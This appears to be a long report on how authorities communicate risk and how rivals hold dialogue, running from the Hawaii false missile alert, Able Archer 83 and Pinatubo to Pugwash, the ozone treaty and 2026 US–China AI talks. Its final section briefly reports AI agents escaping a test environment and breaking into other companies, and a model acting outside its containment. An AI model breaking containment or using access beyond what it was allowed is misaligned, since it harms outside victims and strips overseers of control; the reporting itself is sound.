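At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency sent the alert during an unannounced drill, held at a change of shift, that used a recording containing both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and phone networks, concluded that the employee believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

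The agency's staff realised the mistake almost at once, and the governor, David Ige, knew within two minutes. The Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* notes that the agency did not post a correction on social media until 8:20. Ige posted one at 8:24, and later admitted that he had not known his Twitter password. A correction reached people's phones only at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

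Hawaii's emergency agency was slow to correct its false missile alert because it had a message ready for a missile but none for a false alarm. Nobody wanted to hide the error or doubted the facts. Investigators found that the agency had no plan for correcting a false alarm, as Next TV's *FCC* reported, so staff had to work out what to send and whether federal rules allowed them to send it. The FCC later advised emergency agencies to stop using the words "This is not a drill" in drills, according to WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018).

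### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO used an annual command exercise, Able Archer, to rehearse the procedures for starting a nuclear war. Relations with the Soviet Union were already bad. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the United States was about to put new nuclear missiles in Western Europe.

Around the time of the exercise, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert. American intelligence learned on 4 November that fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron in each regiment, which would have covered at least 108 aircraft if the order applied everywhere. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, told his commander that there was too little evidence to raise the alert level of American forces.

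In early December, American intelligence reported that the alert in Poland had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots wrote in 1989 that he did not know what he would have advised if he had seen this at the time. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode includes his memo and a reply in which the CIA observed that Perroots thought he had made the right judgment for the wrong reasons.

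American officials have disagreed about how dangerous these events were. In 1984 intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was propaganda. In 1990 a presidential advisory board criticised those analysts and concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board relied heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had secretly worked for Britain. He said that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack.

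For *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles searched the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies and found little sign of such fear. An East German military report had described the exercise's script in advance and explained that its nuclear stage did not reflect NATO's real intentions. Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear communications hourly and expected to recognise a genuine order to fire. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership, had held an emergency meeting after the Korean airliner incident, but discussed mostly domestic matters at its first two meetings after Able Archer. The KGB's computerised warning system, which had supposedly raised the alarm, was still a research project, and its list of 292 danger signs was not final until 1986.

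Other evidence suggests the opposite. In an interview published by the National Security Archive (2018), an American group that campaigns to declassify records, the missile forces general Viktor Yesin recalled that his and other nuclear units went on "combat alert". Miles quotes him as saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise. Both statements can be true, because armies take precautions against attacks they do not expect. Miles also writes that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear stage, which would be odd if Moscow had feared that the exercise hid an attack. But Perroots recalled that photographs from about that date showed fully armed Soviet aircraft on alert in East Germany.

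Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, argues that historians went wrong by using American documents to establish what Soviet leaders believed. The available evidence is against the claim that Soviet leaders nearly launched a nuclear strike, though the question is not fully settled because the KGB's archives remain largely closed. The danger may have been greater lower in the chain of command. If Perroots had recommended an American alert, Soviet commanders would have seen real preparations alongside the simulated ones.

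The two sides communicated badly, whatever their leaders thought. NATO had changed its message formats and rehearsed a step-by-step move to full alert, and Soviet eavesdroppers had to guess whether this meant anything. According to his national security adviser, President Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending to be afraid to influence him. As in the formal models of cheap talk, a government that wanted to stop the new missiles had reason to claim it was frightened whether or not it was.

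Some reassuring signals did reach the Soviet side. Reagan's staff kept him, the vice president and the top military commanders out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported that the alliance was not preparing for war. Both signals were more convincing than a public assurance because the Soviet side could check the first and trusted the source of the second.

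### How the failures compare

In the four cases where authorities addressed the public, they left out something people needed to know. The table shows how long they took to correct the message.

| Case | What people heard | What they were not told | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L'Aquila | There was no danger | A large earthquake was possible, and many buildings were weak | None before the earthquake, six days later |
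| BSE | Beef was safe | Its safety depended on removing risky tissue | Almost six years |
| COVID-19 | The virus was not airborne | Scientists disagreed, and ventilation might matter | Nearly 21 months for a full correction |
| Hawaii | A missile was coming | The alert was a mistake | 13 minutes online, 38 by phone |

In three of these cases, officials responded to a lack of proof by denying the risk. Scientists could not predict an earthquake, and officials told the public that there was no danger. Scientists had not shown that BSE infected people, and officials said that beef was safe. Scientists had not proved that the coronavirus was airborne, and officials said that it did not spread through the air. These statements were reassuring, but they were stronger than the evidence. Experiments suggest that officials would have lost little trust by stating the uncertainty, at least as a numerical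 range.

A firm denial is also harder to correct than a cautious one. Hawaii's agency lacked a procedure for issuing corrections, which is easy to fix. The British government and the WHO could have corrected their statements at any time, but they would have had to admit that they had been too confident, which became more embarrassing the longer they waited.

At L'Aquila, scientists and officials each left public communication to the other. Bertolaso wanted the experts to speak so that his department would not have to, while the experts treated their meeting as advice to officials and did not publicly correct De Bernardinis. The appeal court's ruling settles legal responsibility in Italy, but it leaves the people best able to spot a misleading statement with no duty to correct it. An advisory committee could avoid this by agreeing beforehand who will speak and by publishing its own summary.

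### Do people panic?

Fear of panic influenced several of these decisions. The experts at L'Aquila began by discussing rumours that were supposedly causing panic, and the British government worried for years about an alarmist overreaction. Sociologists have looked for mass panic in disasters since the 1950s and have seldom found it. Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of the field, defined panic as flight in which people think only of escape and abandon those around them, which is rare even in terrifying situations.

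In 1979, 11 people died in a crush outside a rock concert in Cincinnati. Newspapers described a stampede, but the sociologist Norris Johnson read witnesses' statements to police and found that many people had tried to help others until they could no longer move. On 11 September 2001, more than 99% of the people below the floors where the planes hit the World Trade Center got out alive, mostly by walking down the stairs in an orderly way. Many had first stopped to collect their belongings or make phone calls, so delay was a bigger problem than a rush to escape.

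Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied more than 14,000 tweets about Hawaii's false alert. In the first 38 minutes, people mostly tried to make sense of the warning, check whether it was true and pass it on. Many were frightened. Afterwards they complained that they had not known what to do and no longer trusted the authorities. This differs from the account in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, which wrote that the alert caused "widespread panic". Tweets are an imperfect record of behaviour, since people running for shelter may not stop to write them, but they suggest that the alert's main fault, apart from being false, was that it frightened people without telling them where to go.

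Officials are right to expect some disruptive reactions. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and about 144,000 people left the area. Shoppers emptied shelves in 2020, and beef sales fell sharply in 1996. But most of these people made reasonable choices with poor information, so the best response would have been to tell them more. The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess have suggested that officials are sometimes the ones who panic, because they fear losing control of the public, and Bertolaso's phone call fits that description fairly well.

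This research mostly concerns short emergencies in which people could see the danger and knew roughly how to escape. Nobody has studied how people would react to a credible announcement that humanity might not survive the year.

### A warning that worked

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years when it began to steam in April 1991. Philippine and American scientists could not say whether or when it would erupt. In May they introduced a five-level alert scale for officials. Level 3 meant an eruption was possible within two weeks, and level 4 meant one was possible within 24 hours. The scientists also showed officials and residents a video of what eruptions had done elsewhere.

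As the signs grew stronger, the scientists raised the alert level and authorities evacuated tens of thousands of people, including most of the staff of a large American air base. The eruption on 15 June was one of the largest of the century. Several hundred people died, many when roofs collapsed under wet ash, but the US Geological Survey and its Philippine counterpart estimated that the warnings had saved at least 5,000 lives.

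At L'Aquila, the experts' uncertainty became an excuse for saying there was no danger. At Pinatubo, the alert scale gave officials instructions they could act on before the scientists were sure. The scientists also spoke to the public themselves, and their scheme required them to wait for a set period after activity declined before lowering the alert, in case the lull was temporary.

They also had advantages that the Italian experts lacked. A volcano usually gives clearer signs than a fault, and moving people away from one mountain is easier than emptying a city for months. Chris Newhall and Raymundo Punongbayan, who led the two scientific teams, later described their success as narrow. Many people had doubted the warnings, and the main evacuations finished only days before the eruption.

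### Selection and hindsight

Inquiries usually follow disasters, so their records contain few of the occasions when the same behaviour did no harm. Suppose one in a hundred swarms of small earthquakes leads to a destructive earthquake. Officials who called every swarm harmless would be right 99 times and face an inquiry once, but someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that reassurance always ends in disaster. Evacuating a city every time would save lives once and cause 99 false alarms. In 1985 Giuseppe Zamberletti, then Italy's minister for civil protection, evacuated part of Tuscany for fear of an earthquake that never came, and critics accused him of spreading alarm. He was president of the committee that sent experts to L'Aquila in 2009, though he did not attend their meeting.

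The example does not excuse De Bernardinis, because "no danger" would have been untrue in all one hundred cases. It is fairer to judge a message by the evidence available at the time than by the outcome, but this requires records from before the disaster, and people who know the outcome find it hard to ignore. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers an account of a nineteenth-century war and told some of them who had won. Those who were told rated that result as more likely than the other volunteers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

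The presidential board that studied Able Archer had this problem, and admitted that its criticism of the 1984 analysts drew on information those analysts did not have. Secrecy makes the problem worse. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the State Department has removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's memo, from its official history. Because there are so few nuclear crises to study, a change in the evidence about one can alter how dangerous such crises appear in general.

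Of the five cases, only Able Archer may have threatened humanity's survival as it unfolded. The cases are therefore better evidence of how messages fail than of how often they would fail in an existential emergency, when even a 38-minute delay might be too long.

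## Dialogue between rival governments and their scientists

A direct link between Moscow and Washington had been open for twenty years when NATO held its Able Archer exercise in 1983, but Soviet officers still had to guess what the exercise meant.

The effect of Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts or former officials of rival states) is hard to measure because governments that want an agreement are also more likely to talk. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani therefore follows a single case step by step. She asks whether the talks changed anyone's mind, whether the new view reached people with power, and whether those people would have decided differently without it.

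### The Washington–Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exchanged messages through foreign ministries and embassies. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a 3,000-word letter proposing a settlement. According to Crypto Museum, the Americans needed about 12 hours to receive, decode, translate and interpret it. *In case of emergency* recounts that by then a second message had arrived, with the added demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to guess whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or lost control of his government.

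Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, traces the hotline between Washington and Moscow to a paper that the United States submitted to a disarmament conference on 12 December 1962. A suggestion for a direct link as early as 1958 had failed, but after the Cuban Missile Crisis the Soviet Union quickly accepted the idea, and the two governments signed an agreement in June 1963. The hotline was a pair of teletype machines, not the red telephone shown in films and television (Smithsonian Magazine).

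The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious test in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, in which the superpowers backed opposite sides. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the area only to investigate. The hotline was designed for this kind of message, since Soviet commanders could have mistaken the aircraft for an attack. Two days later Kosygin used it to warn that Israel's advance might lead to a clash between the superpowers, and Johnson moved a fleet closer to Syria. Miller observes that the hotline can be used for threats as easily as for reassurance. President Jimmy Carter later said he had used it for one of his toughest messages to Moscow.

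Nobody can say whether the hotline has prevented a war, because the governments have kept many of the messages secret and because in 1967 both leaders already wanted to avoid fighting each other. A fast channel could also do harm if it hurried leaders into decisions or bypassed diplomats who understood the situation better. A hotline also doesn't help if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. North and South Korea have used their hotline for routine daily business, but have also cut it off when tensions rose.

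Still, the hotline costs little, and neither side has to trust the other's promises to use it. It only has to be useful on the rare occasions when both leaders want to avoid a war and one of them is about to misread a situation.

### Pugwash and missile defence

Scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries first met in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, with money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton. They had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy with scientists on the other side of the Cold War. The Pugwash Conferences still take place. Their best-known claimed influence was on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited each superpower to two sites for missiles that shoot down incoming missiles. A 1974 amendment reduced this to one.

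American scientists had argued that missile defences would make both sides less safe. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and could destroy 700 of the other's by striking first. Without defences, the victim can retaliate with the remaining 300, which should be enough to deter the attack. Now suppose each side adds interceptors that can stop 300 missiles, though a full first strike can still overwhelm them. Whoever strikes first now escapes retaliation, so in a crisis both sides have a reason to attack before the other does. Each could restore its deterrent by building more missiles, probably for less than the interceptors cost, which would speed up the arms race.

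Soviet leaders did not find it obvious that missile defences would fuel the arms race. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967, Kosygin angrily replied that defence was moral and offence was not. The Soviet government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972.

In *Arms control physics*, the physicist von Hippel credits conversations between American and Soviet scientists in 1964 with helping to change the Soviet government's position. He names two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, who then helped to persuade their government. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, a history of how scientists and peace movements influenced Soviet policy, makes the fullest case for this account. Rani re-examined Evangelista's evidence, and the table lists the steps that must be true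 for the account to be correct.

| Step | Evidence for it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| American scientists changed Soviet scientists' minds | The head of the Soviet delegation was sceptical in January 1964 and sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans | Few records of what other Soviet scientists thought |
| The Soviet scientists would not have changed their minds anyway | They had little other contact with Americans | Some Soviet citizens reached the same view by reading and reflection |
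| They persuaded Soviet leaders | They had personal and institutional links to the top, and leaders began to use the argument | Almost no record of a direct appeal |
| The leaders would otherwise have refused the treaty | The armed forces had been developing missile defences | Leaders may already have decided that the defences would not work |

The evidence is strongest for the first step, which took smaller meetings as well as the main conferences. The smaller meetings grew out of friendships made at Pugwash and gave the Americans several chances to persuade the same people. The Americans also presented the treaty as good for the Soviet Union, whereas American journals discussed missile defence from an American point of view.

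The Soviet government had hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda and watched its own delegates closely. In 1967 political leaders noticed that a prominent Soviet scientist had argued for limits on missile defence at a conference while a Soviet military official argued against them. That December, officials attended a meeting of a smaller Soviet–American study group. Surveillance made it harder for the scientists to speak freely, but it also gave the American argument for limits another way to reach the leadership.

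According to notes of a 1994 conversation, published by Russian Peace and Democracy as *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Evangelista had worked in the Soviet archives and found less there than he might have hoped. One document, a draft report from September 1972 in Millionshchikov's papers, credits Pugwash proposals with the ABM Treaty, the Limited Test-Ban Treaty, the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and two other agreements. Millionshchikov was judging his own movement, and a list that includes most of the arms treaties of the period is weak evidence of Pugwash's influence on any one of them.

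Soviet scientists told a similar story in the 1980s. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a letter in which they reminded American colleagues that the Americans had persuaded them against missile defence. They had a reason to emphasise this, because President Reagan had announced a large new missile defence programme and they wanted to know whether the Americans still believed their own argument. Even so, their account matches the Americans' memories, and crediting a rival did little for the prestige of Soviet science.

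Rani considers two explanations of the Soviet decision about equally likely. The first is that leaders had concluded that missile defences would not work, so they gave up little, gained a diplomatic success, and did not need the scientists' argument about stability. The second is that leaders were still optimistic about the technology and needed the scientists to talk them out of it. On these odds, the probability that Pugwash was decisive is at most about one half, and lower if its argument might never have reached the leaders or if American officials would have persuaded them anyway. Rani still counts the case as a big win for Track II diplomacy, which seems generous.

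The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty may not have reduced the danger of nuclear war much. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was about to build a defence against a full-scale attack, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing quickly after 1972. Rani thinks the treaty's main benefit was to improve relations and make later arms talks easier. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

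The scientists advised on the same question again in the 1980s. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* reports that the space scientist Roald Sagdeev led several studies which advised the Soviet Union not to copy Reagan's programme, but to rely on much cheaper ways of defeating it. People inside the Soviet system were now making the argument that Americans had made in the 1960s.

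### Epistemic communities and the ozone layer

The American and Soviet opponents of missile defence were an example of what the political scientist Peter Haas calls an epistemic community. In 1992 he defined this as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. Physicists as a whole are not an epistemic community by this definition, since some of them design missile defences.

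Haas argued that leaders who face an unfamiliar technical problem often do not know what serves their country's interests, so they ask experts. If members of the same expert community advise several governments, those governments may come to want compatible things before any bargaining starts. In the formal models of promises, by contrast, each side already knows what it wants and is unsure only about what the other will do.

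The theory predicts that governments will change their policy after members of the community gain posts or influence, and that governments without such advisers will lag behind. Haas found this pattern in efforts to clean up the Mediterranean. But leaders choose their advisers, and a minister who already wants stricter rules may hire scientists who agree.

Haas also applied the idea to the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but not to limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which every member of the United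 Nations has since joined, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase them out completely.

Science, industry and trade rules all helped governments agree to limit CFCs. About 150 scientists from several countries had produced a joint assessment by early 1986, so the negotiators did not have to argue over rival national studies. The negotiators set aside the Antarctic ozone hole, because nobody had yet established its cause, and relied on the longer-term forecasts. After 1987 the treaty's technical panels recruited engineers from companies that made or used CFCs. These engineers knew which substitutes worked, and many of their employers wanted early notice of how the market would change. Governments could then tighten the limits without guessing what was feasible.

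The trade rules discouraged countries from staying outside the agreement. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and could restrict imports of products that contained them. A country that refused to join would lose customers and suppliers, and its disadvantage grew as more countries joined. In the formal models, this corresponds to changing the payoffs so that a country does better by cooperating once enough others have done so. From 1990, richer members also paid poorer ones to switch away from CFCs.

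Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, gave much credit for the agreement to informal workshops in 1986, where officials, scientists, companies and campaigners could discuss options without defending a national position. The main American industry group supported international limits that September. However, the United States had strong reasons to act even without this dialogue. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency expected benefits of more than $1.3 trillion even if the United States acted alone.

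By these figures, protecting the ozone layer was a much easier problem than most catastrophic risks. The figures also depended on the science, since nobody would have counted the cancers without knowing that CFCs caused them. Dialogue probably made the agreement faster and better designed, but it did not have to overcome a strong temptation to cheat. Climate change is a rough comparison, with even larger scientific assessments and yearly meetings of diplomats, but cutting emissions costs far more, and global emissions are higher than when the talks began.

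Scientists can also help detect violations after a treaty is signed, as they did with the ozone treaty. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Air measurements had exposed the cheating, so other governments did not have to rely on anyone's assurances.

### Scientists' talks on AI

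The closest counterpart to Pugwash for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists that began in Britain in October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

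These statements show that prominent scientists on both sides can agree on a list of dangers, something that took Pugwash years on missile defence. But the signatories spoke for themselves and could not commit a government or a company. No inspectors check whether systems cross the red lines, and nobody has to stop if one does.

Unofficial talks may have contributed to an agreement in November 2024 between President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been holding such talks, known as Track II, on military AI since 2019. As with Pugwash, the order of events is consistent with unofficial talks influencing governments, but neither government has released records that would show a link. The promise was also easy to make, since neither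 leader had any obvious wish to give AI that decision.

### Official US–China contacts

American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed there to start a new round of talks on AI safety.

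On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). According to China's commerce ministry, the first round of the two countries' new AI dialogue took place within trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI.

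Governments can agree on wording while disagreeing about what it means. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that the governments meant different things by "stability". The incident channel could have the same problem, because either government could decide that a particular failure was not an "incident". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

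Using the channel can also mean revealing more sensitive information than using the 1963 hotline did. A leader can explain where his aircraft are going without giving away much, but a government that reports a dangerous failure in one of its AI models may reveal how advanced the model is, or that the failure can be turned into a weapon. In Ding's model of AI laboratories, private warnings reduced the danger of provoking a rival because the rival did not hear them, whereas on this channel the rival receives them.

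Bessent set out wider aims in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi differed in public when they met again in Shenzhen the following week. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

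Bessent then announced that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would allow a drone to choose its own target in a minor operation. A human could also count as "involved" by approving hundreds of targets a day with a few seconds for each. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

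By early December 2026, the two governments had held talks and agreed to create a channel. The limits on military AI had been stated but not yet put into practice, and no other country with nuclear weapons or advanced AI had taken part.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies open to the rest of the world. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Both cover only civilian AI, so they cannot discuss the military uses that Trump and Xi talked about in Shenzhen.

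Like the early ozone assessments, the UN's scientific panel on AI could give governments one account of the evidence to argue from. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. American scientists sit on the panel, but a country that rejects it will find it easier to ignore the findings. The panel also has a harder job than the ozone scientists had, because AI companies hold much of the evidence about their most advanced models, whereas the ozone scientists could measure chlorine in the stratosphere.

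The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. It cannot make rules, and its co-chairs publish a summary of the discussion. Its main achievement so far is letting countries that were not part of the US–China talks be heard. Campaigners at Citizens' Track on AI want ordinary citizens to take part in the next meeting.

### Do talks buy time or replace commitments?

Some critics think that rivals use talks to gain time. After the May summit, CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Xi's emphasis on stability seemed intended to prolong the trade truce and win China "more time and strategic space". The comment was about relations in general, but it applies easily to AI, where China needs time to develop its own advanced chips.

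The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, while Pugwash scientists were celebrating it, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments that had ended their own programmes gave up nothing they wanted to keep in return for the Soviet promise, but they misjudged the danger for years.

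A rival gains time from talks only if the other side slows down during them, and so far the United States has not. It kept its chip export controls out of the September talks and tightened them in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. The former officials whom Chow quotes add that talks let Washington see China's advances and weaknesses. That is a good argument for American participation, though China presumably learns about the United States in the same way. The critics' objection would be much stronger if the two sides began to negotiate a joint slowdown, and answering it would then require verification.

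The other complaint is that leaders use dialogue to look responsible while they avoid commitments. The ozone talks suggest that a weak agreement can lead to a strong one, since the Vienna convention contained no limits and the Montreal Protocol followed within thirty months. But the 1992 climate convention copied that approach with less success. People can also make generous pledges and then break them, as Barrett and Dannenberg's players did when the threshold was uncertain. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues more modestly that Washington and Beijing should get into the habit of talking before they need to. This habit is valuable even without a treaty, as long as officials do not present the talks as one.

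Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline have long exchanged test messages every hour, so each side knows the other end is staffed. The United States and China could name the offices that will run the AI channel, publish the kinds of incident that require an alert, and hold a joint exercise. Outsiders could check some of this progress without access to secrets.

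## Dialogue between AI companies, employees, evaluators and governments

Before a government can warn a rival about a dangerous AI failure, it has to learn of the failure, usually from the company whose model failed. AI companies are hard partners in this dialogue because they hold most of the evidence, compete with one another, and gain or lose money depending on the rules that result.

### Why companies are hard partners

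Several cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models came to light in July 2026. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, sent the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a list of questions and asked for the logs. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. He wanted to know, among other things, how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside the restricted environment meant to contain it. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold information, since logs of a break-in can help future attackers. But Casar could not check this, and a single member of Congress cannot force a company to answer.

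Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals.

The companies also want different rules. That summer Anthropic did not sign an open letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Three days later it published its own position (Willison, 2026). The company said it had never advocated banning such models, but called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic sells access to models it does not release, so a crackdown would protect its business whether or not it also protected the public.

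### What earlier initiatives achieved

Companies in other industries have faced similar suspicions and joined multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which they agree on standards with campaigners, unions or governments. In 2020 the nonprofit MSI Integrity reviewed 40 of these initiatives and concluded that they had failed to hold companies to account, though it still thought them useful for learning and building trust.

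Promises without checks have a poor record. The American chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to cut pollution and improve safety, but at first the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties. The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996 and found that members improved more slowly. One likely reason is that some firms joined to benefit from the programme's reputation.

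Inspections can also shield companies from scrutiny if inspectors check the wrong things. Before the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, auditors working under a retailers' scheme had visited a factory inside it. They checked working conditions but not whether the building was structurally sound.

Within weeks, clothing brands and unions signed the legally binding Bangladesh Accord. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published what they found. Brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs, and unions could take a brand to arbitration. By 2018 factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards found in the first inspections. A parallel programme run by North American retailers gave unions much less power but reported similar progress. Features the two programmes shared, such as published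 inspections and the loss of orders, may therefore have mattered more than arbitration.

Publication is not always necessary. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. Its inspectors report confidentially, and chief executives hear how their plants compare with others. However, the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The plant's owner replaced its top managers only after the federal regulator closed the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. Private criticism worked much better after the regulator had shut the plant down.

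In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and nine others joined later. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on how well they had kept these commitments, and the average was just over half of the available points. The scores were based on public disclosures, so a company that kept its commitments without disclosing it would have scored badly. The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a forum for companies and civil society, in 2020, saying it had not seen the partnership change its corporate members' attitudes.

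### From the employees' letter to the accord

By the summer of 2026, AI companies were themselves reporting reasons for alarm. Axios reported that on 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development and disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies.

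A week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes as a single sentence. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison soon reported 1,324. The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it ever became necessary, as Nolan explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

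The letter was easy to support because its request was modest. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, so it had support from company leaders as well as staff. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI agreed that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", but did not say how to tell when that point had come.

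On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In the post, which Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), his main charge was that the companies cared more about beating each other.

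Coxon's warning cost him money, which made it more credible. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. People who suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful have less reason to suspect him, because he gave up his stake. Giving it up is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it does not show that he was right.

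Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, stayed at the company but shared some of Coxon's concerns. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) reports that he admitted the company had no clear solution for aligning superintelligent AI with human values. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he judged current models low-risk.

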